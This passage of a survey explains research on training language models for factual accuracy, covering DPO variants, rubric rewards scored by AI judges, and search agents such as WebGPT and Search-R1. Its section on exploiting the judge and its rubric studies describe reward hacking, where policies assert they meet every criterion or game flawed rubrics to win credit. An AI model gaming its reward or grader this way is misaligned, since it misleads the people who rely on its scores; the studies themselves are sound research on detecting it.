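| DPO with confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

The Wikipedia version's share of wrong claims was 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers. Applying the method to Llama 2 Chat itself produced a smaller improvement, raising accuracy from 75% to 83% in biographies and from 64% to 68% in medical answers.

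The team used FactScore for both training and evaluation, so it also paid people to check answers from the older Llama 1 model against Wikipedia. By these human ratings, accuracy in biographies rose from 58% to 85%, about the same gain as FactScore measured. Accuracy in medical answers rose from 66% to 84%, a gain of 18 points compared with 27 under FactScore. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but FactScore overstated it for medicine. The answers also became less conversational, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

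Like GRPO, DPO reinforces any false sentences in the chosen answer. It also makes true sentences in the rejected answer less likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence as correct or incorrect and trains only on the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the incorrect ones of the rejected answer. *MR-Align* (2025) extends factuality training to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, and builds on KTO instead of DPO.

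### Separating the loss from fresh answers

PPO and DPO use different losses, and PPO trains on new answers from the current policy while standard DPO uses a fixed set. Comparing them directly can't show which difference matters. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by keeping the DPO loss and changing how often the model that generates the answers received the policy's latest weights.

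All their runs began with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For mathematics questions, a program checked the final answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. For real prompts from ChatGPT users, a reward model scored the answers, and the best and worst formed a pair. Offline DPO used answers the starting model had generated before training. The team also ran GRPO, which used new answers at every step. Math500 measures accuracy, and GPT-4o judged answers to the open-ended prompts in the other two tests.

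| Training | New weights for the generator | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

With the loss held constant, fresh answers added 5 points on Math500, 23 on AlpacaEval 2 and 12 on Arena-Hard. With fresh answers in both runs, switching the loss from DPO to GRPO changed scores by at most 4 points, sometimes up and sometimes down. Most of offline DPO's disadvantage in this study therefore came from its old answers. The answers didn't have to be perfectly fresh, since updating the generator only every 100 steps still gave 58.9 on Math500.

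Fresh answers help because they include the policy's new mistakes, which the old pairs don't contain. Fresh pairs may also reduce likelihood displacement. In the online mathematics runs, the chosen answers' probability did not fall much, though pairing right answers with wrong ones may have helped too.

Online DPO needs a reward model or checking program to judge new answers as they appear, which offline DPO avoids. If it uses a reward model, the policy may learn to exploit that model's errors. Contrary to Lanchantin and colleagues, *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that offline DPO improved steadily and kept its gains, while online DPO stayed close to the baseline. *CroCo* attributes this to the policy exploiting errors in an external reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model for open-ended prompts, so that can't be the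 whole explanation. The reward model may have been less reliable in some of the languages that *CroCo* covers.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies that favour online training but argues that offline methods are still worth developing. These methods remain the practical choice for a team that has a fixed set of human comparisons and no reliable way to judge new answers.

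Neither kind of training guarantees correct answers. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with online DPO only on the ChatGPT users' prompts, its AlpacaEval 2 score almost doubled, but its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When trained on both kinds of question together, the model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6% on AlpacaEval 2.

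## Scoring parts of an answer and using written criteria

A single score for a long answer doesn't show what was wrong or missing. An account of the 2008 financial crisis could score 0.6 because of a false date, a missing cause or a rambling ending. Researchers have tried scoring each sentence separately, and they have tried listing what a good answer should contain and checking each point.

### Marking errors in each sentence

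*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a dataset called QA-Feedback to test sentence-level scoring. Each question comes with Wikipedia passages containing the evidence for an answer. Workers read one model answer per question, marked its errors and rewrote it without them. Two workers seldom marked exactly the same words, so the team scored fixed units of text instead.

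| Type of error | Unit scored | Agreement between workers | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| Facts that are false or missing from the passages | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

The agreement on missing information is less impressive than it looks because workers called 75% of answers incomplete. Two people who each gave that label to a random 75% of answers would agree 62.5% of the time.

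The same workers also made ordinary comparisons, judging all six pairs among four answers. Each task took about six minutes per question, while writing a good answer takes about 15. A reward model trained on the ordinary comparisons picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs. The completeness model picked the more complete answer in 70.9% of pairs, but a program had derived the completeness labels from the workers' corrected answers, which may have made the labels easier to predict.

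Wu and colleagues trained one reward model for each type of error and added its reward at the end of each unit of text, such as a sentence, whereas ordinary RLHF gives the whole answer one score. In their example, a model is asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. It first claims that water takes longer to boil there, then correctly adds that water boils at a lower temperature. With weights of 0.3 for relevance and 0.5 for facts, the first sentence earns 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 because it is relevant but false, and the second earns 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 because it is relevant and true.

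The team trained a small T5 model with each kind of reward, and workers compared the two models' answers to 200 test questions. They preferred the sentence-level model's answer on 61 questions (30.5%) and the ordinary model's on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. That difference could easily be chance. The gain in completeness is clearer, at 39 wins to 19. Workers also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in the sentence-level model's answers. Ordinary preference training had reduced factual errors too, but it added irrelevant and repeated material.

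The separate rewards conflict with one another. When the team removed the relevance reward, answers grew about three-quarters longer because the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual reward, it gave short, direct answers and invented facts. Doubling the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers shorter, but the share of sentences that passed the factual model fell from 86% to 76%. Someone still has to decide how much irrelevant text to accept for a more accurate answer.

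### AI judges and written principles

Having people mark sentences costs about as much as having them compare answers. Using a language model as the judge is far cheaper because it reads the question and answer and returns a verdict within seconds. It can also score every answer the policy generates during training.

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, was an early example. A language model read two answers alongside a principle from a written list and chose the answer that better fitted the principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and used reinforcement learning as usual. The language model judged harmlessness, while people supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The general approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

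*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric rewards back to Constitutional AI, but notes that Constitutional AI used the same principles for every task. A general principle such as "choose the more accurate answer" works only if the judge can already tell which answer is more accurate. AI judges also share some human biases, including a preference for long answers.

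A criterion written for one question can supply knowledge the judge lacks. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of explaining why water expands when it freezes. A judge can check whether an answer mentions hydrogen bonding just by reading it, but has to know the science to check whether the explanation is "scientifically accurate". The researchers had four AI judges apply both kinds of criterion and measured how well each agreed with a fifth. The average kappa was 0.72 for criteria that contained the fact and 0.61 for those that left it to the judge, though there were only 59 criteria of the second kind.

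### From written criteria to a reward

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace rubrics to educational testing and stress that a grader should be able to check each criterion independently. Turning a rubric into a reward takes four steps:

1. A person or a language model writes criteria for the question and gives each a weight.
2. The policy generates several answers.
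3. An AI judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria met and divides by the total weight. GRPO then uses the result like any other reward.

In symbols, the reward is

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit, a measure of the acidity, by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents. It then recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky. GPT-4o turned this reference answer into seven criteria, four of which appear below with their original weights.

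Suppose the policy generates four answers. A recommends all 780 units at once. B recommends 150 without explanation. C shows the calculation, recommends 150 and explains why. D does the same and also notes how severe the acidosis is.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
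| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.79 | 1.19 |

Training would make C and D more likely, as it should. But A and B receive the same reward, although A recommends more than five times the reference dose. Doubling the weight of the dose criterion would give A 0.24 and B 0.48. The reward is still one number for the whole answer, so GRPO would also reinforce any false sentence in D that no criterion covers.

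The wording of criteria also matters. The full rubric includes a "pitfall" criterion that begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection". Gunjal and colleagues gave pitfalls a positive weight in training because they assumed each one described something the answer should do. A judge that took this criterion literally would reward an answer for not mentioning the risks.

### How well rubric rewards work

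Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, a program added up the weights as above. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best overall. Compared with training on a judge's rating without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and of 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

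A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer it was based on. The team trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
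| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Rubric generated from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that reference into a rubric added another 4.2. Most of the improvement over the bare rating came from giving the judge the right information. The weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference by only 0.3 points in the table, though Gunjal and colleagues describe the difference as significant. HealthBench is also a favourable test for the method because it grades with rubrics and the team used the same judge for training and testing. The gain was much smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed correct answers.

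Two systems from 2026 try to improve the criteria. QUBRIC starts with the question, because a request such as "explain machine learning" has too many good answers for any rubric to list. But simply narrowing the question can make things worse. In one example, a user asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A language model rewrote this to ask for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline, and the criteria required an exact figure from that document. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so their scores were identical and gave GRPO no training signal.

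QUBRIC extracts key points from several strong models' answers, then builds a scenario around one or two of those points. In this case it asked about a powerlifter with a reading of 1,450 ng/dL. Ten of the 13 new criteria, such as ruling out natural causes, separated good answers from bad ones. QUBRIC also compares a strong model's answer with the policy's own to find what the policy tends to miss, and it discards questions that are too easy or too hard.

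*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), developed at Alibaba, trains the policy to write new criteria as well as answers, because some criteria stop being useful as the policy improves. Once every answer meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects GRPO's advantages. For each question, the policy generates eight answers and four sets of criteria. A frozen copy of the original model removes invalid criteria, and a separate frozen model grades the answers. The policy receives a higher reward for criteria that distinguish between answers and for sets that rank the answers much as the other sets do.

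| System and test | Before | Simpler rubric training | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| QUBRIC, Arena-Hard difficult prompts | 71.0 | 68.6 | 76.5 |
| QUBRIC, average of three reasoning tests | 56.4 | 58.1 | 62.7 |
| EvoRubric 8B, average of five tests | 48.3 | 52.9 | 56.3 |
| EvoRubric 14B, average of five tests | 54.5 | 59.0 | 61.1 |

For QUBRIC, the simpler training used the original questions, and for EvoRubric, it used fixed, model-written rubrics. Rubric training on the original questions lowered the Arena-Hard score, so using a rubric doesn't always help. QUBRIC itself lost 1.7 points on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact formatting instructions. Its results on the reasoning tests come from a single run, while EvoRubric's are averages over three.

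People compared EvoRubric's answers to 50 medical questions with those of a similar system in which an untrained model wrote the new criteria. They preferred EvoRubric's answers 42% of the time and the other system's 28% of the time. With so few questions, that difference could be due to chance. EvoRubric's clearest advantages were in conciseness and relevance.

### Learning rubrics from expert comparisons

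Writing a rubric for every question takes an expert a long time, while comparing two answers is quicker. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used comparisons to train a model to write rubrics. They hired 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare long research reports. At least three of them judged each of 5,651 pairs, and the majority's choice became the label.

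The rubric generator takes a question and writes weighted criteria, which an AI judge uses to score two reports answering it. The generator's reward is +1 if the report that experts preferred scores higher and −1 otherwise. It also loses a point if the rubric's format is unusable and gets a bonus if another AI judge rates the rubric coherent and relevant. GRPO trains the generator on the total reward.

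| Method | Agreement with experts' majority choice |
|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 48.8% |
| GPT-5 comparing the reports directly | 59.9% |
| GPT-5 writing a rubric for each question | 60.8% |
| Trained generator, AI judge's reward only | 61.5% |
| Trained generator, expert comparisons only | 64.8% |
| Trained generator, both | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance. Most of the trained generator's advantage came from the expert comparisons. Accuracy was low throughout, partly because the team kept only the two best reports for each question, which made the reports in each pair hard to tell apart.

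The generator built by Lv and colleagues may have more room to improve than their paper suggests. Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, and the paper treats this as a practical ceiling and concludes that the generator closes most of the gap to it. But the generator had to predict a majority vote, which is less noisy than one person's choice. The ceiling would be 71.4% only if experts all agreed on some pairs and chose at random on the rest. If every pair were equally hard, a model that always picked the better report would match the majority about 92% of the time. The true ceiling probably lies between these figures.

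Rubrics with only modest accuracy were still useful as a reward. The team trained an open research model, Tongyi-DeepResearch, with different rubrics and tested it on DeepResearch Bench, where AI judges grade reports on 100 questions. The model scored 41.8 without rubric training, 43.4 with GPT-5's rubrics and 49.3 with the learned rubrics.

### Exploiting the judge

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus random noise, much like a human grader's impression. Training goes wrong when the policy gains reward by increasing the bias.

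An answer can do this simply by asserting that it is correct or meets every requirement. *OPD Before RL* (2026) used phrase matching to find such answers, then had a language model regrade them with instructions not to reward these claims alone. Their mean score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though some of the fall may be because the second grading was stricter in general. At one stage of training, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of questions, so the rubric could no longer be used to rank them.

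Mahmoud and colleagues measured how such errors grow. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and fairly weak, or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit, and counted a credit as wrong if three leading models from different companies all rejected it.

| Training judge | Wrong new credits, medical | Wrong new credits, science |
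|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several requirements and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. Splitting compound criteria would help only with the first kind of mistake.

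*Rubric Dropout* makes the reward harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. When a stronger judge scored an 8-billion-parameter model, dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The peak scores hardly changed, so stopping training at the right moment would capture much of the same benefit, but finding that moment normally requires a stronger judge.

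Mahmoud and colleagues propose a less resource-intensive way to find the point in training where answer quality peaks. They give the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and then compare how likely it is to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the probabilities were closest within 100 steps of the point where the three stronger judges gave their highest scores.

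### When the criteria are wrong or incomplete

Even a judge that applies a rubric perfectly will give bad scores if the rubric is wrong. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested rubrics for questions that demand an answer the evidence doesn't support. One task asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The supplied excerpts reported no trials on preventing infection and gave no such probability. A Claude Sonnet model still wrote a criterion that gave full marks for "0.0%", treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer designed to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest one scored 36.

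Across 150 such tasks, the rubrics from eleven models could be exploited in this way 8% to 26% of the time. These rates depend heavily on the model that decides whether an answer is dishonest. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, three checking set-ups gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%.

A rubric can also fail because of what it leaves out. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives cases in which a poor answer earned full marks because a generated rubric lacked an essential factual check or defined something too loosely. Mahmoud and colleagues found that this can affect training as a whole, even with a strong judge. After the medical model was trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the three leading models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

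| Quality, on a 7-point scale | Change after rubric training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% went to checking whether claims were true or penalising unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing all the ways it could be wrong. After training, the answers were longer and made more claims, including more false ones. The evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric were also AI models with their own biases.

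The model trained with the stronger judge kept improving on HealthBench throughout training. But HealthBench puts 76% of its weight on things an answer should include, so gains on it may partly reflect longer answers that cover more points. This is less of a concern for EvoRubric, which penalises excessive length and whose answers people found more concise.

### What people still decide

With rubrics, much of the human judgement goes into choosing the criteria rather than judging individual answers. For HealthBench, physicians decided what a good answer to each medical question should include. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics generated from reference answers worked about as well as human-written ones, but the references had to come from experts or stronger models. If the recommended 150 units of bicarbonate were wrong, the rubric would reward every answer that gave that dose.

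Expert criteria seem to matter most when the rubric stays fixed. In tests by Guan and colleagues with a fixed rubric, using expert criteria instead of generated ones raised the HealthBench score from 38.9 to 41.8. When the policy could add criteria during training, the score was 44.6 when it started with expert criteria and 45.1 when it started with generated ones, a difference within the normal variation between runs.

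Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics reviewed EvoRubric's final criteria for 20 of the 3,000 medical questions used in training. They found 39% of the criteria invalid when the system ran without its automatic validity check, and 5% when it ran with the check. Without the check, the trained model scored lower on one medical test than it had before training.

Human labels can also guide the choice of judge. Zhang and colleagues compared five AI judges with people on 100 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. Agreement ranged from 75% to 86%. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly passed 25 answers and wrongly failed none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly passed one and wrongly failed 13. A policy can exploit a lenient judge more easily, while a strict judge withholds credit from good answers. The annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have raised the agreement.

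Learned rubrics also reflect the preferences of the experts who made the comparisons. In the data from Lv and colleagues, agreement between experts (kappa) was 0.50 for reports on law and 0.35 for reports on the arts. A rubric for an arts report therefore depends more on which experts the developer hired than a rubric for a law report does.

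## Questions that need search and several steps

Some questions need facts that a model hasn't memorised, or several facts that it can only find one after another. Developers can connect the model to a search engine, but the answer then depends on a series of queries and pages, any of which can introduce an error. Early systems that used search learned from people's judgments of the finished answer and its sources. Many newer ones learn from a program that checks a short final answer.

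### WebGPT

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that could use a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary containing the question, part of the current page and a few other details. This summary was its only memory of earlier steps. The model replied with one command, such as running a Bing search, following a link, scrolling, quoting a passage or stopping. Quoting a passage saved it as a reference, along with the page's title and domain name. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved passages.

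GPT-3 couldn't use these commands without examples, so Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between model answers. More than 90% of the questions in each set came from ELI5. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations and trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons. They used the reward model for reinforcement learning with PPO and for best-of-n sampling.

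The references were included largely to help the graders. Checking whether a quoted passage supports a claim is much easier than checking the claim from scratch, which can take research and expertise. Clear instructions are also easier to write for this task, so graders agree more often.

The best version of WebGPT used the 175-billion-parameter model and returned the best of 64 answers. Graders preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the Reddit comparison, the team removed WebGPT's references and hired new graders, who received only brief instructions. Nakano and colleagues consider the 56% result more meaningful because both sets of answers had references to check, whereas many ELI5 questions on Reddit get only a few low-effort replies. A model that only imitated the demonstrators probably wouldn't beat them,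 so the 56% result suggests that training on comparisons improved WebGPT's answers.

Best-of-64 helped much more than reinforcement learning, although both used the same reward model. Against the model trained only by imitation, best-of-64 won 68% of comparisons and reinforcement learning won 58%. Nakano and colleagues suggest four possible reasons:

- Best-of-64 uses far more computation on each question.
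- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more sites and choose between answers after seeing what each attempt found. A single attempt has to make do with whatever its own searches return.
- The reward model had learned mainly from answers by the imitation model and best-of-n. It may therefore have been easier for reinforcement learning to exploit.
- Reinforcement learning needs careful tuning, and best-of-n doesn't.

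Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-n was hardly better than best-of-n alone. Reinforcement learning also made the model's answers less varied, so best-of-n had a narrower range of answers to choose from.

On TruthfulQA, 75% of WebGPT's answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 but worse than people. Some errors came from poor sources. For example, when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues warn that their training rewards references that graders find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

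### GopherCite

DeepMind took a similar approach, with simpler search and more focus on evidence, in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022). Its 280-billion-parameter model, GopherCite, supports each answer with a word-for-word quote. The system sends the user's question to Google, rather than having the model choose its own queries, and the model reads long extracts from the results. When the model writes a quote, the system allows only text that appears in the source, so the model can't invent a quote.

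Graders called an answer "plausible" if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply to the question, and "supported" if the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose which of two answers they preferred, and about 33,000 of these comparisons went into training a reward model.

The best versions gave plausible and supported answers to 80% of 115 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset and 67% of 121 questions from ELI5. Natural Questions' own reference answers scored 83.5%. When the system declined the third of questions with the lowest reward model scores, the rates for the rest rose to about 90% on Natural Questions and about 80% on ELI5. The ELI5 questions were probably easier than most, because the team kept only those whose top Reddit answer included a link.

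As with WebGPT, choosing among many answers reduced the benefit of reinforcement learning. When the system gave the first answer it generated, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 50% to 61% on Natural Questions and from 36% to 46% on ELI5. When the system chose the best of 64 answers, reinforcement learning still helped on ELI5, but on Natural Questions the model without it scored higher (80% against 75%, with overlapping margins of error).

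### Why a supported answer can be false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA. They collected one set of ratings for each answer together with its quote, and another for the answer alone, using TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect answers as a guide for the second set.

| Rating | Original Gopher model | GopherCite |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible and supported | – | 59.3% |
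| Truthful | 31.0% | 22.4% |
| Informative | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| Truthful and informative | 21.2% | 22.2% |

Graders found more than half of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but fewer than a quarter were true. It was truthful less often than the original model, probably in part because it almost always gave a definite answer.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them, and quoted a summary of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotes were genuine and matched the answers, but one described an advertisement and the other a work of fiction.

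Better instructions to graders could catch some of these cases, but requiring a quote also makes some true answers hard to support. Hardly anyone writes a page explaining that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a model that gives the true answer has nothing to quote. GopherCite did better when asked how much of the brain people use, because it could quote an article debunking the myth that we use only 10%.

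A short quote also can't support every kind of true claim. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a model would have to list every president's occupations. A quote from a real study can mislead if other researchers have failed to replicate the study's findings. The "supported" rating measures how well an answer fits one passage, and the passage may be wrong, unrepresentative or not meant literally.

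### Training search with a checkable answer

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, trained models to search without demonstrations or human comparisons. One attempt at a question works as follows:

1. The model reasons in writing about what it needs to know, then writes a search query between two markers.
2. A program pauses the model, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the top three passages to the text.
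3. The model reasons about the passages and either searches again or gives a final answer.
4. The program compares the answer with a reference. The reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.
5. PPO or GRPO updates the model, ignoring the retrieved passages.

The last step excludes the passages because the model didn't write them. When the team included them in the update, average accuracy fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

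People still wrote the questions and reference answers, but nobody had to judge the model's attempts. *ReSearch* (2025), another system from the same month, also learned from final answers without examples of good reasoning steps.

Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested on those two datasets and five others. The table shows exact-match accuracy for 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. Questions in the first four datasets require linking two or more facts, and those in MuSiQue require up to four.

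| Question set | One search, no further training | Reinforcement learning, no search | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 29.9% | 24.2% | 43.3% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.5% | 27.3% | 38.2% |
| MuSiQue | 5.8% | 8.3% | 19.6% |
| Bamboogle | 20.8% | 29.6% | 43.2% |
| Average of three single-fact sets | 44.2% | 34.6% | 52.5% |

A single search works poorly for linked questions because the model often needs the first result to know what to search for next. Search-R1 improved most on the linked questions, but it still got four out of five MuSiQue questions wrong. Smaller models gained less. A 3-billion-parameter base model trained the same way scored 4.9% on MuSiQue, compared with 4.7% for a single search.

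Small models struggle partly because exact match gives them little to learn from, since GRPO gets no signal from a question when every attempt fails. Token F1 instead gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the reference is "Saul Bellow", the answer "Bellow" scores 0 on exact match but 0.67 on F1.

Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, compared these rewards on a Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters. They tried exact match, F1, and F1 with a small minimum reward for answers in the right format, and trained three models with each reward. Training with exact match gave the worst results every time, even when the test measured exact matches. The best model's average accuracy across seven test sets rose from 9.2% to 35.2%, but the team used the same test questions to choose the best point in training, which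 inflates the result.

Partial credit can reward wrong answers. An answer of "17 March 1978" scores 0.67 when the correct date is 17 March 1977. Jayadas and colleagues also cite an earlier study of larger models in which training on F1 led the model to stop giving final answers. They couldn't say what determines whether this happens.

### One reward for a chain of steps

A reward at the end doesn't show which steps deserved it. Researchers call the problem of working this out credit assignment.

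Suppose the question is "In which city was the singer who recorded *The Speckless Sky* born?" The model has to find the singer, Jane Siberry, and then her birthplace, Toronto. It makes four attempts:

| Attempt | What happens | Answer | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Finds the singer and her birthplace | Toronto | 1 | +1 |
| B | Finds the same pages but misreads them | Montreal | 0 | −1 |
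| C | Finds the wrong singer | London | 0 | −1 |
| D | Learns only that she is Canadian, and guesses | Toronto | 1 | +1 |

GRPO gives every word in an attempt the same credit, so training discourages B's good searches as much as C's bad ones and encourages D's lucky guess as much as A's sound research.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, derive a formula for the overall credit that successful searches receive. Adding up the advantages of all the attempts that found the evidence gives

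n · p(1 − p) · Δ / s

Here n is the number of attempts, p is the share that found the evidence, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Δ is the accuracy of the attempts that found the evidence minus the accuracy of those that didn't. In the example, half of each group answered correctly, so Δ is zero and finding the evidence earns no credit overall. If C had also guessed Toronto, the total would be −1.15, and finding the evidence would be penalized overall.

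Real models make the same kinds of mistake. One model that Liu and colleagues trained looked up the colour of the cue ball in pool and found a passage mentioning white cue balls, but answered "red". When asked which way the Earth orbits the Sun, it correctly answered "counterclockwise", although none of the passages it found gave the direction.

A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with Search-R1's method became more accurate on all seven question sets. On Bamboogle, its accuracy rose from 12% to 28%, but the share of its correct answers for which the retrieved passages contained the reference answer fell from 84.0% to 42.9%. The model also became less likely to retrieve such passages at all.

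This doesn't happen in every case. Across all seven sets, the average share with evidence rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, and with a 30-billion-parameter model, the share on Bamboogle rose from 86.2% to 93.2%. Bamboogle also has only 125 questions. The check is crude, since a passage can contain the right words without supporting the answer, and it can't detect evidence for a "yes" or "no" answer. Although answering from memory isn't always a fault, it leaves the user with no source to check, and the remembered fact may be out of date.

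### Rewarding individual steps

The obvious remedy is to reward good steps as well as good answers. Chen and colleagues note that judging the steps can also expose "spurious reasoning", in which flawed steps lead to the right answer by chance.

Liu and colleagues slightly adjust the ordinary advantage. When an attempt finds the evidence but ends in a wrong answer, their method penalises the answer a little more and the search a little less. A correct answer gets slightly less credit if the attempt missed evidence it could have found. No advantage changes by more than 10%. In the Toronto example, B's useful searches would still have an advantage of −0.95 at best, and D's guess would keep at least 98% of its credit. The correction can still matter because it always favours searches that find evidence, while the ordinary credit for them can cancel out across attempts. With the 3-billion-parameter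 model, the average share of correct answers with evidence rose from 76.9% to 93.4%.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) rewarded each search for the new evidence it found. In one example, the model has to find the dynasty of the father of Burma's monarch from 1171 to 1174. It must identify the king, Naratheinkha, then his father, Narathu, and then Narathu's dynasty. One search found evidence for the king and for Narathu's dynasty, but not for Narathu being the king's father. A simple measure of coverage gives this search two-thirds of the available credit, while a stricter one gives it a third because the dynasty doesn't count until the model has established who the father was.

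The team also compared adding this credit to the reward for the whole attempt with giving it only to the query that found the evidence. All the models started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the scores are average F1 across seven question sets.

| Reward | Added to the whole attempt | Given to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer and simple coverage | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Final answer and strict coverage | 52.8 | 53.0 |

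Training on the final answer alone gave a score of 51.3. Giving simple coverage credit to the query worked best, with a gain of 3.1 points overall and 4.8 on multi-step questions. The trained model found more of the evidence than the original, but answered about as well when both had found the same amount, so the reward seems to have improved its searching more than its reading.

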